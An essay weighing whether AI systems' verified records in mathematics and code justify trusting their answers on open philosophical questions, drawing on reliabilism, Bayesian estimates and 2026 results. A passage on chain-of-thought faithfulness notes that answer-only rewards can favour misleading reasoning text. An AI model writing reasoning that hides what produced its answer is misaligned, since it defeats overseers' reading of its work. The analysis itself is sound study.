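# Does reliability on checkable tasks carry over to open philosophical questions?

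## What can be checked, what cannot, and where philosophy falls

Language models now prove new theorems, write working software and forecast world events, and people can find out whether the results are right. Some writers hope these systems will also help answer philosophical questions, such as what the living owe to future generations. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, written as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that AIs able to answer the important moral questions correctly are possible in principle. Bentham's Bulldog considers the main obstacle to be that people generally can't verify philosophical answers, so it is unclear how an AI would come to know them.

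How much that obstacle matters depends on what checking involves. On 23 November 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about whether some easily defined mathematical expressions are impossible to compute efficiently. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the previous ones. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof passed three independently built checking programs, but nobody had yet documented a full review by human mathematicians.

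The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record at forecasting such choices has already forecast hers. If the predictor forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside. If it forecast that she would take both, it left the opaque box empty. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what the box contains. Should she take one box or two?

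Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. People who take one box can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more. A programmer could write both arguments in Lean and both would pass, because each conclusion follows from its premises. The disagreement is over the premises, namely whether a rational person should treat her choice as evidence about what is in the box or count only what the choice causes.

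A question is *checkable* if some procedure can confirm its answer and people accept that procedure whichever answer they favour. The second condition matters most. Computer scientists had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, was true. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Someone who believed the hypothesis can look for an error in the disproof, but can't claim that the question would remain open even if the disproof were correct.

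Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the original problem. In October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. A committee of five physicists later dealt with a similar gap in OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. They compared the code directly with the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning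 fundamental physics is trustworthy*. A check can therefore confirm a result whose proof the examiners don't fully understand, provided they agree on what the formal statement means.

An *open philosophical question* is one on which informed people disagree and for which there is no agreed way to check the answer. Both conditions are necessary. For example, Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made a cup of soup and vanished. No test could confirm this, but nobody disputes it, so the question isn't open.

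*Reliability* is the share of correct answers that a way of reasoning gives over a stated range of questions. A student who gets 95% of school algebra right has no known reliability in topology until somebody tests her on it. Nobody can mark answers to open philosophical questions, so although a system may well have a true success rate on them, any evidence about that rate has to be indirect.

### Five reasons an answer goes unchecked

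Some answers can be checked, but only with more expert time than is readily available. In early 2026 eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems whose solutions had never been made public. In the organisers' trials, AI systems confidently returned proofs of all ten, and two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without experts, who are few and busy. Poor writing makes checking even harder. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read an AI-written paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

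Other checks are easy but come late. A forecast of Japan's population in 2060 can be checked against a census, but not until then. Forecasters shorten the wait by building a track record on events a few weeks or months away, and AI systems have begun to do the same.

Some questions also clearly have a factual answer that we cannot check in practice. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of whether stars that have receded beyond the visible universe still exist. No telescope will ever show that they do, but hardly anyone doubts it, because the physics that implies it has passed tests on things we can observe.

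An experiment on Newcomb's problem is easy to describe but would not settle which choice is right, because people disagree about what would count as a check. If a thousand people faced the boxes and the predictor was right 99% of the time, those who took one box would leave with about $990,000 on average, and those who took both with about $11,000. Defenders of both answers expect this result. One-boxers take it as vindication, while two-boxers reply that the predictor rewarded a disposition to take one box, and that every one-boxer gave up another $1,000 they could have taken without losing anything.

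Finally, some philosophical questions may have no correct answer. Is it worse for one person to die, or for a billion people to have a mild headache for an hour? Some philosophers think the answer is independent of anyone's opinion. Others think it depends on what people would value after ideal reflection, and others think people only have attitudes about it, which can't be correct or incorrect. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truth does depend on idealised attitudes, AI would have an easier job, because what people would care about in hypothetical circumstances is verifiable. That doesn't seem to follow, because philosophers also dispute which circumstances count as ideal. He argues more convincingly that nobody can verify whether morality reduces to attitudes in the first place.

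Some claims can be checked given enough money or time. When a check is impossible in practice, as with claims about distant stars, people can rely on a method that has passed tests on similar cases. Neither approach works when people disagree about what would count as a check or when a question has no answer, and most open philosophical questions have one of these problems. This is partly because questions tend to leave philosophy once people agree on how to test them, as the question of whether matter consists of atoms did when it passed to physics. Some parts of philosophy can still be checked, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises or whether two principles contradict each other, but a system could be excellent at judging both and still start from the wrong premises.

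Writers on AI safety divide philosophical competence along roughly the same line. *Weak philosophical competence* is skill at complex questions that ultimately have empirical answers. These answers can't be tested in practice, but a clearer framework may still give better predictions. One such question is whether the people affected by an AI system's plan would, if better informed, regard its outcome as terrible. *Strong philosophical competence* covers every philosophical question, including those of metaethics (what moral claims are and whether any of them are true), which seem to have no empirical basis.

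There is a decent case that developers will achieve weak competence, because it is useful for many tasks and they can select for it. Researchers can build a toy setting, withhold the known answer from the system, have it reason towards that answer, and keep whichever training methods do best. They can't do this for metaethics, because they have no known answer to withhold. However, the definition of weak competence is loose enough to cover both particle physics and the science of consciousness, and a system could be superb at either while badly misjudging what people would later regret. Success in several such fields would count for more if the system had trained on none of them, since it would be harder to attribute to specialised practice.

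### How developers make models, and why they favour cheap checks

Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of mostly human writing. The result is a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text and has had no training by reward. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that this stage tends to lead towards human-level performance because it trains the model to imitate.

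Training on human preferences usually follows. People compare responses and pick the ones they like better, and a *reward model* learns from those choices to score whole responses without a reference answer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The score reflects which responses people prefer, and on a philosophical question those may or may not be the true ones.

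*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the preference score with an automatic check. The model receives a problem and writes a *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Training then makes similar chains of thought more likely if the final answer passes the check and less likely if it fails. Developers repeat this over a very large number of problems.

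Toner says so many of those problems come from mathematics and code because software can grade them at scale. A program can run a calculation, pass a proof to a proof checker or run code against tests. With human graders, a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay for, and harder tasks need scarcer and more expensive graders. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought this limit would keep AI systems from solving problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad in real time. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Within weeks OpenAI reported a gold-medal score from a model that it said it had not trained specifically on Olympiad tasks. Automatic grading also helps after training, because a developer can let a model try a problem many times and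 keep the attempt that passes.

Toner distinguishes between having a right answer and being easy to check. Whether a given reaction pathway will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes laboratory work. A poem that must satisfy a list of constraints has no single correct version, but a program can check many such constraints at once. Developers therefore use RLVR on tasks that are easy to grade. They are trying to extend it to more subjects by having one language model grade another, which can be done in any subject, including philosophy. Toner cautions that nothing guarantees the grades will track what the developer cares about. This has to be tested subject by subject, and open philosophical questions have no answer key to compare the grades with.

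### The record in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which also reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean formalization could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Mathematicians were already using such systems themselves. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints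 acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. AI also has a strong record in code, though the same model need not lead in both fields. By July 2025 an OpenAI model had taken second place in the final of a programming contest, writing code for nearly ten hours. In September 2026 Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

The October release also shows how much a reliability figure depends on the range of cases it covers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems solved out of 4,000, or about 9%. OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems. The model looks much more reliable if only the published manuscripts are counted, since by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired another fourteen, together roughly 2% of them. But that left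 only four days to find mistakes, and OpenAI chose what to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to release the problems that the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). To judge the model's reliability, outsiders would need that list, and they would also need to know how often the model gave up and how often it returned a wrong proof with full confidence, as earlier systems did on eight of the ten First Proof problems.

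## Arguing from a track record to a new kind of question

Even if outsiders had the list of unsolved problems that Sutherland wants, they would learn only how reliable the model is in mathematics. They would need a further argument to conclude anything about its reliability in philosophy. The most natural one draws on *process reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

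In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman observed that the ways of forming beliefs that people already regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth, and Goldman proposed that this is why people count the resulting beliefs as justified. He explained degrees of justification the same way. Someone who watches a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a more justified belief that it is one than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because glimpses of distant animals mislead people more often. The process matters even when the belief could not have been false. In another of Goldman's examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning, and his belief isn't justified.

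On this account, the believer doesn't have to know that her process is reliable or be able to explain it. A person can still be justified in a belief after forgetting the excellent evidence she once had for it. Similarly, it seems someone could be justified in believing an AI system's answer without understanding how the system reached it. This extends Goldman's view by treating the model's computations as part of the process, since he counted only what happens inside the believer's own nervous system. Reliability is also a matter of how often beliefs are true, which we can describe without a theory of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) identifies this as a major reason for the view's appeal.

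Arguing from a track record also seems to avoid the *problem of the criterion*, which Roderick Chisholm revived in 1973. To tell good ways of forming beliefs from bad ones, we need to know which beliefs are true, but to know which beliefs are true, we need a good way of forming them. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, traces the problem to the sceptics of ancient Greece and doubts that it has a complete solution. The usual practical response is to assume that we know some things and reason from there. That works badly for Newcomb's problem, since one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to assume. A track record seems to help because both sides accept proof checkers and software tests. They could use these to find out which systems are reliable, then ask those systems about Newcomb's problem, without first agreeing on what good philosophy is.

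The argument would go as follows:

1. The system is reliable on checkable questions.
2. The process that produces its answers to those questions also produces its answers to philosophical questions.
3. So the system is probably reliable on philosophical questions.

The first premise is true of some systems over some ranges of questions. The conclusion follows only if the second premise is also true and the process works about as well on the new questions as on the old ones. Goldman pointed out that people ordinarily assume this and expect the success rate they have observed to continue in realistic circumstances. He later gave the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but nobody would infer that the machine makes good soup.

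### Which process?

Smith looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, asked which process has to be reliable for her belief to be justified. The particular events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and only a type of event can have a success rate. Smith's case belongs to endlessly many types. She formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She recognised a maple from a typical view of its leaves, which is more reliable. She also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane, and people are generally bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions.

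This is the *generality problem*. Conee and Feldman accept that a reliabilist can always pick a type that gives the intuitively right verdict, but they want a general rule for picking it, one that produces sensible verdicts without relying on a separate judgement about how good the person's evidence is. They examined rules based on common sense, science and conversational context, and called the prospects "worse than bleak". Michael Bishop replied that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the problem. Conee denied this in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013). An overview on PhilArchive leaves open whether any proposed solution succeeds.

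The same freedom in describing the process can make a model look reliable at philosophy when it is hopeless at it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, of which 980 are checkable and 20 are philosophical. It gets 95% of the checkable ones right and every philosophical one wrong. Its reliability is 93% if the process is described as "answering questions", but zero if it is described as "answering philosophical questions". Someone who knew only the 93% figure would trust the model's answers about ethics far too much.

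We can test the second premise without fully solving the generality problem. It is enough to find a description of the process that fits both the mathematics and the philosophy, and under which success is about equally likely in each. Conee and Feldman's example of brief and hasty scanning shows why a shared description isn't enough by itself. You can tell from a glance out of the window that there is a tree in the backyard, but not exactly how many leaves it has.

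The description "the model's chain of thought" fits both kinds of question, since the model writes one whatever a user asks, but it is about as broad as "a glance". If a model's chains of thought usually end in correct theorems, we can infer little about how often they end in correct moral claims unless we already have some reason to expect the two rates to be similar.

"Search corrected by a checker" is a much better description of how some of the record came about. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, and agentic AI systems often work inside conventional software that guides and verifies their output. In these cases, the reliability belongs to the model and the checker together. A model that guesses wrongly 99 times and correctly once will look excellent if the checker discards the 99 failures.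 Open philosophical questions have no such checker, so a user may well receive one of the wrong answers.

Not all of the record depends on such help. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an old question about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean or anything else outside the model's chain of thought had played a part. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. If so, the model worked without a checker, as it must when someone asks it about population ethics. This is the best case for the second premise. But developers have trained the models behind such successes heavily with automatic checks in mathematics and code, so their skill may work without a checker only in those fields.

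A third description is "weighing intuitions". Much of philosophy consists of this, for example when someone asks whether a billion mild headaches could really be worse than a death and adjusts a theory to suit the answer. Mathematicians also have intuitions about which statements are likely to be true and which approaches might work, and a model must do something similar to choose among possible proofs. However, the finished proof doesn't rely on those intuitions. If a hunch about an intermediate result was wrong, the proof fails. In ethics, the hunch often stays in the argument as a premise. A model's mathematical record therefore contains almost no evidence about how good its intuitions are when nothing corrects them.

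The record does support trusting a model to work out what follows from given premises, a skill both subjects require. A model that can write a long proof is very likely to follow both arguments about Newcomb's problem correctly. Goldman noted that nobody can expect reasoning to produce true beliefs from false premises, so he called reasoning *conditionally reliable* if its conclusions are mostly true when its starting beliefs are true. For a conclusion to be justified, the starting beliefs must be justified as well.

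Progress in mathematics mostly improves a model's logic. Suppose a philosophical argument has four independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a model draws the right inference from them 95% of the time, the chance of a sound argument is about 39%. Perfect logic would raise this to only about 41%, while premises with a 90% chance of being true would raise it to about 62%, even if the model still drew the right inference 95% of the time.

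### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

All of this assumes that we know roughly what a model does when it reasons. The most obvious evidence is its chain of thought, but recent experiments give some reason to doubt that this text produces the answer.

When Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task, Quanta Magazine reports. In the same 2025 work, a model trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid reasoning but still gave the correct solution. A 2024 paper from New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Another 2025 paper, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that when leading open-source models answered benchmark mathematics questions,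 between 30% and 60% of the steps they wrote had minimal effect on the answer. Removing half of the steps barely reduced performance.

If 30% to 60% of the steps have hardly any effect, the other 40% to 70% have more, so these results don't show that the text is useless. The dots suggest that a model can sometimes benefit from the extra computation of writing more tokens, whatever the tokens mean, but the meaning could still matter in harder problems. Researchers on both sides also accept that findings about smaller open-source models may not hold for the latest commercial ones. In a well-known set of results from Apple, models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. Bubeck dismisses this as the product of a training quirk that newer models don't have. But those results were about accuracy, and a model could get every answer right even if its written reasoning was irrelevant to how it reached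 them.

Outsiders can't easily run the experiments on the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw chains of thought. When Bubeck said that anyone could look at the reasoning behind the unit distance proof, he was referring to a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. There is also reason to expect some mismatch between a model's chain of thought and its actual reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores the final answer, so a misleading chain of thought that reaches the correct answer gets the same score as an honest one. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, thinks the chances are "not very high" that such training encourages faithful reasoning text.

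Reliabilists hold that a process can be reliable even if nobody can describe it. Goldman mentions people with extraordinary powers of calculation who can't report how they do it. This matters little in mathematics, since others can check a proof however the model found it. A philosophical argument can also be good regardless of where it came from, and a reader can assess its logic for herself. But if she can't assess a premise, she may accept it because the model seems to have thought carefully about it. That appearance of care is poor evidence for the premise if the model's text doesn't reflect what led to its answer.

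Kambhampati's explanation is less favourable to the second premise. He suspects that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", in which the intermediate text makes the model more likely to reproduce something resembling the reasoning in its training data. Success would then depend on having plenty of similar, good examples in that data and a reward that picks out the right ones. Open philosophical questions have the examples but lack the reward. Kambhampati doesn't consider his explanation settled, and a new solution to an old research problem is hard to explain as retrieval unless the word covers quite a lot of recombination. For now, nobody can establish from a model's written reasoning that it uses the same process for both subjects.

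### How far a record should change our minds

A track record in mathematics might still be some evidence about philosophy, even if we can't say what process links the two. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way of working out how much. Let R be the claim that a model is reliable in philosophy and S the fact that it has a strong checkable record. Then

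P(R | S) = P(R) × P(S | R) ÷ [P(R) × P(S | R) + P(not R) × P(S | not R)]

Suppose that before looking at the record we give R a probability of 0.3, and that a model that is reliable in philosophy has a 0.95 chance of a strong checkable record. Out of 1,000 models, we would then expect 300 to be reliable in philosophy and 285 of those to have a strong record. If 30% of the 700 unreliable models also have a strong record, that adds 210 models, so 285 of the 495 with strong records are reliable in philosophy, or 58%. If 90% of the unreliable models have a strong record, that adds 630, and the share falls to 285 of 915, or 31%.

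| Share of philosophically unreliable models that have a strong checkable record | Probability that a model with such a record is reliable in philosophy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 30% |

The prior and the 0.95 are the same in every row, so the result depends only on how often a model that is bad at philosophy would still be good at mathematics and code. Depending on that rate, the record can nearly triple our confidence or leave it unchanged.

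Nobody has measured what share of philosophically unreliable models have strong records on checkable tasks, because that would require knowing which models are bad at philosophy. But there are reasons to think the share is high for current systems. Developers train heavily on checkable problems and would be unlikely to release a flagship model that couldn't do mathematics. If 95% of leading models have strong records, and 95% of the philosophically reliable ones do, then 95% of the unreliable ones do too, and a strong record is no evidence that a model is reliable at philosophy. Evidence that mathematics and philosophy draw on a common ability would lower the estimate of this share.

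A longer track record does not always add much evidence. With the 30% figure, a strong record in mathematics multiplies the odds that the model is reliable in philosophy by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. If a strong record in code were independent evidence of the same strength, it would multiply the odds by 3.2 again and bring the probability to 81%. But if nearly every model that is excellent at mathematics is also excellent at code, the code record adds almost nothing to the mathematics record. The seven-hundredth theorem also adds almost nothing, because it only makes us surer that the model is good at mathematics, which we already knew.

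A weak record is more informative than a strong one. In the first version of the example, only 15 of the 505 models without a strong record (3%) are reliable in philosophy. In the version with the 90% figure, 15 of 85 are (18%). Both rates are well below the 30% we started with. So a record on checkable tasks may be more useful for ruling models out than for choosing among those that pass.

If a model has a 58% chance of being reliable, the chance that a given answer is correct still has to be calculated separately. Suppose a reliable model picks the right side of a two-sided question 80% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. Before we see the record, the chance that the model is right about Newcomb's problem is 59%. With the record, it rises to 67% if the 30% figure is correct, and stays at about 59% if the 90% figure is. In either case, a philosopher who had thought about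 the problem for years would have little reason to change her mind.

### Asking the model to mark its own work

Perhaps a model could supply the missing evidence by marking its own answers to philosophical questions. Suppose it answers 100 of them, then marks every answer correct. A user who accepts those marks can conclude that the model scored 100 out of 100.

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who makes the same mistake with a fuel gauge. She never checks the gauge against anything else. Whenever it reads full, she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right again, and after enough trips she concludes it is very reliable. A gauge stuck on full would have given her the same perfect record. This kind of reasoning is called *bootstrapping*. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any theory faces a similar problem if it lets people gain knowledge from a source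 before they know the source is reliable. William Alston had discussed the underlying pattern in 1986 under the name *epistemic circularity*, which arises when the case for trusting a source relies on that source.

In the Bayesian example, a model would approve its own answers whether its philosophical judgement was good or bad. If it would give itself full marks either way, those marks shouldn't change the probability that its judgement is good. Having a second model check the answers doesn't help much if it learnt from the same texts and preferences, since it is likely to approve the same mistakes.

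Self-assessment can still reveal errors. If a model recommends one box in 60% of its attempts at Newcomb's problem and two boxes in the other 40%, it can't be right more than 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. A model might also find that its view of headaches contradicts its view of deaths. But passing such tests shows only that the model's answers are consistent, and people with very different moral theories can all be consistent.

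A reliabilist can reply that this demands too much. We can't show that perception is reliable without relying on perception, or that memory is reliable without remembering past successes, yet we know many things through both. Goldman's account requires only that a process be reliable, not that the believer be able to show it. If a model has good philosophical judgement, people who believe its answers may already have justified beliefs.

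I think the reply is right about justification and doesn't help with the decision people face.

If two models held opposite views about Newcomb's problem, a defender of each could say that her belief is justified if her model is reliable. Both defenders would be correct about that conditional, but neither would have given the other a reason to switch. This rarely happens with perception, because people who look at the same tree mostly agree about it, and someone who misjudges a distance soon discovers the mistake by acting on it.

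### Computational reliabilism

Scientists already depend on computer simulations with far more steps than anyone could check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) asked what entitles scientists to believe the results. Their answer, *computational reliabilism*, is that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers who consider a method of testing simulations reliable to explain why. They describe four sources of evidence for a simulation's reliability, nearly all of which are scarce in philosophy.

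The strongest source is work on verification and validation. Verification establishes that a program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with real-world measurements. Lean offers something like verification for philosophical arguments, but they have no equivalent of validation because there is no measurement both sides would accept.

Researchers can also compare simulations built in different ways. Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that tracked the movement of whole populations. If such different models give the same result, it is less likely to be an artefact of either. Agreement among language models is weaker evidence, since they are trained on much of the same writing and may share its biases.

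One of the other two sources is a history of successful and unsuccessful use, which for language models is the track record itself. The other is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. Experts also disagree on open philosophical questions.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and warns against reading too much into accuracy. He says reliability is a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, and the network sorted them with about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that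 it hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network didn't take into account.

He adds that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, although critics said IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but the example shows how a record can fail to carry over even when the task is nominally the same. Proving a theorem and judging a moral theory are much less alike than treating cancer in one country and treating it in another.

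Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for the approach. The first is how the credentials of a testing method pass to the results of the system it tests, the second is the difficulty of dealing with errors in a system that nobody can see into, and the third is that an artefact's reliability may depend indispensably on its internal features. The third problem bears directly on the argument from a track record, because the second premise is a claim about what happens inside the model. Two models could have identical records in mathematics while only one of them used the same process for philosophy, and testing them on more mathematics would not show which one.

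Durán and Formanek also acknowledge that the methods used to show that a simulation is reliable must be reliable too, as must whatever is used to check those methods. They say they can't answer where this chain of checks ends. In mathematics it ends, for practical purposes, with proof checkers that everyone accepts. For a model's views on ethics, it soon reaches somebody's philosophical judgement, which people who disagree with the model are likely to dispute as well.

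## Whether one general ability serves mathematics and philosophy alike

A track record in mathematics would be much stronger evidence about reliability in philosophy if both subjects drew on the same ability. The simplest argument for such an ability starts from the fact that humans do both.

### What natural selection produced without aiming at it

Natural selection favoured traits that helped people survive and have children, and being right about philosophical questions such as Newcomb's problem didn't help with either. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have still come to know some philosophy, for example that logical positivism is false and that average utilitarianism is the wrong moral view. Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be verified by observation, but that principle itself seems to be neither. Average utilitarians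 rank outcomes by average well-being. If everyone alive were in agony, their theory would favour creating more people in slightly milder agony, because that would raise the average.

Evolution didn't select for the ability to find philosophical truth, so Bentham's Bulldog infers that it selected for a broader faculty of reason, which turned out to work in philosophy too. Building a superintelligent AI might produce the same faculty. He thinks developers may have an advantage over evolution, because they want systems that think clearly about important subjects and can aim for that more directly.

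One might object that people know about morality only because moral facts are facts about human attitudes. He replies that this can't explain how people know whether God exists or which theory of time is true, since neither depends on anyone's attitudes. That's fair, but philosophers disagree about both questions, so they are poor examples of things people know.

His two better examples seem to call for different abilities. Noticing that positivism fails its own test takes little more than logic, and a model that can prove new theorems would surely notice it. Rejecting average utilitarianism requires judging that creating people in agony makes things worse, and logic can't supply that judgement. Bentham's Bulldog considers whether an AI that feels neither pleasure nor pain could see why pain is bad. He answers that models trained on human data will probably pick up human intuitions, and he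 notes that current models do agree that pointless intense pain is bad. But in that case the model gets the premise from human writing, not from its skill at proving theorems.

The philosopher Sharon Street drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from evolution in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). If moral truth is independent of our attitudes, and selection shaped our moral intuitions without regard to it, their being mostly true would be a remarkable coincidence. Reasoning may have since corrected the worst of them, but it has to start from intuitions too. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reflection might only make beliefs more coherent, leaving someone with the wrong starting points in error. He could see things "going either way".

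### Whether philosophy has methods of its own

If philosophers reason in much the same way as scientists, a system that can do science should be able to do philosophy. Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, argues that they do. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), he calls philosophy a science, though not a natural one, and compares its methods to those of foundational mathematics. Both use deduction and *abduction*, which means choosing the theory that best explains the evidence. A review of his book *Doing Philosophy* lists fit with the data, simplicity and unifying power as the usual criteria for that choice.

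*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, considers what Williamson's view of philosophy would mean for AI. Williamson usually argues that each supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences either misdescribes one of them or is insubstantial. If he is right that their methods overlap heavily, an AI that can use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy. He also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, in which case many copies of an AI could work on parts of a problem at once. The post nonetheless considers Williamson less likely to be right than his main opponent in this debate, Wei Dai.

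Williamson's comparison gives only limited support to the argument from AI systems' mathematical record. Mathematicians can't settle some foundational questions, such as whether to accept a new axiom of set theory, by proof from the existing axioms. They instead use abduction, judging the new axiom by what it would explain and how well it fits with the rest of mathematics. AI systems have earned their reputation almost entirely by proving things from accepted axioms. This shows great skill at deduction but is weak evidence about their skill at abduction, which is where philosophers tend to get stuck.

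Success in the natural sciences would be better evidence than success in mathematics of skill at choosing the theory that best explains the data. But physicists with rival theories accept the same instrument readings, whereas a moral philosopher's data include judgments that other philosophers may reject, such as whether sparing many people a headache could justify letting one person die. Two philosophers could follow the same rule for choosing theories and reach opposite conclusions because they started from different judgments.

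Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has long written about AI safety. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do to try to answer confusing questions when they have no established method. A mathematical dispute ends when someone produces a proof, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but in philosophy no fixed number of rounds may be enough. Dai compares philosophy to a *general Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can go back and edit its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and leaves the correct answer, but an observer can never tell whether another edit is coming.

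Dai suggests that philosophy may be a general method for solving any problem, but a painfully slow one. People used it to work out how to do science and mathematics, and they now use those faster methods instead of philosophising about each problem from scratch. If that's right, a model could become superb at the faster methods without acquiring the ability that people used to find them.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and updating a hidden state of mind that changes how one does the other two. He thought machine learning might manage evaluation but doubted that it could capture the other two activities, because there are few examples of new philosophical ideas to learn from and nobody can observe the hidden state. Models have since become much better at proposing ideas, at least in mathematics, so his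 doubt about that now looks less justified. The hidden state is still a problem, since philosophers publish their arguments but rarely describe the long process by which one argument stopped seeming convincing and another started to. Dai adds that without understanding this process, nobody could tell whether a trained imitation of it would reach the same answers.

A reply to the 2026 post offers a different reason to think philosophy is special. Logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics, and *Solomonoff induction* does something similar for science. It assigns a starting probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with higher probabilities for shorter programs, and revises them as data arrive. No computer can run it exactly, but it gives a precise standard for ideal prediction. Philosophy has nothing comparable. But mathematicians proved theorems for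 more than two thousand years before anyone invented set theory, so people can be reliable in a subject without a formal account of it. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence that philosophy needs a different ability, though it is a stronger reason to think we would struggle to recognise philosophical ability in a machine.

### Why good cryptographers can be poor philosophers

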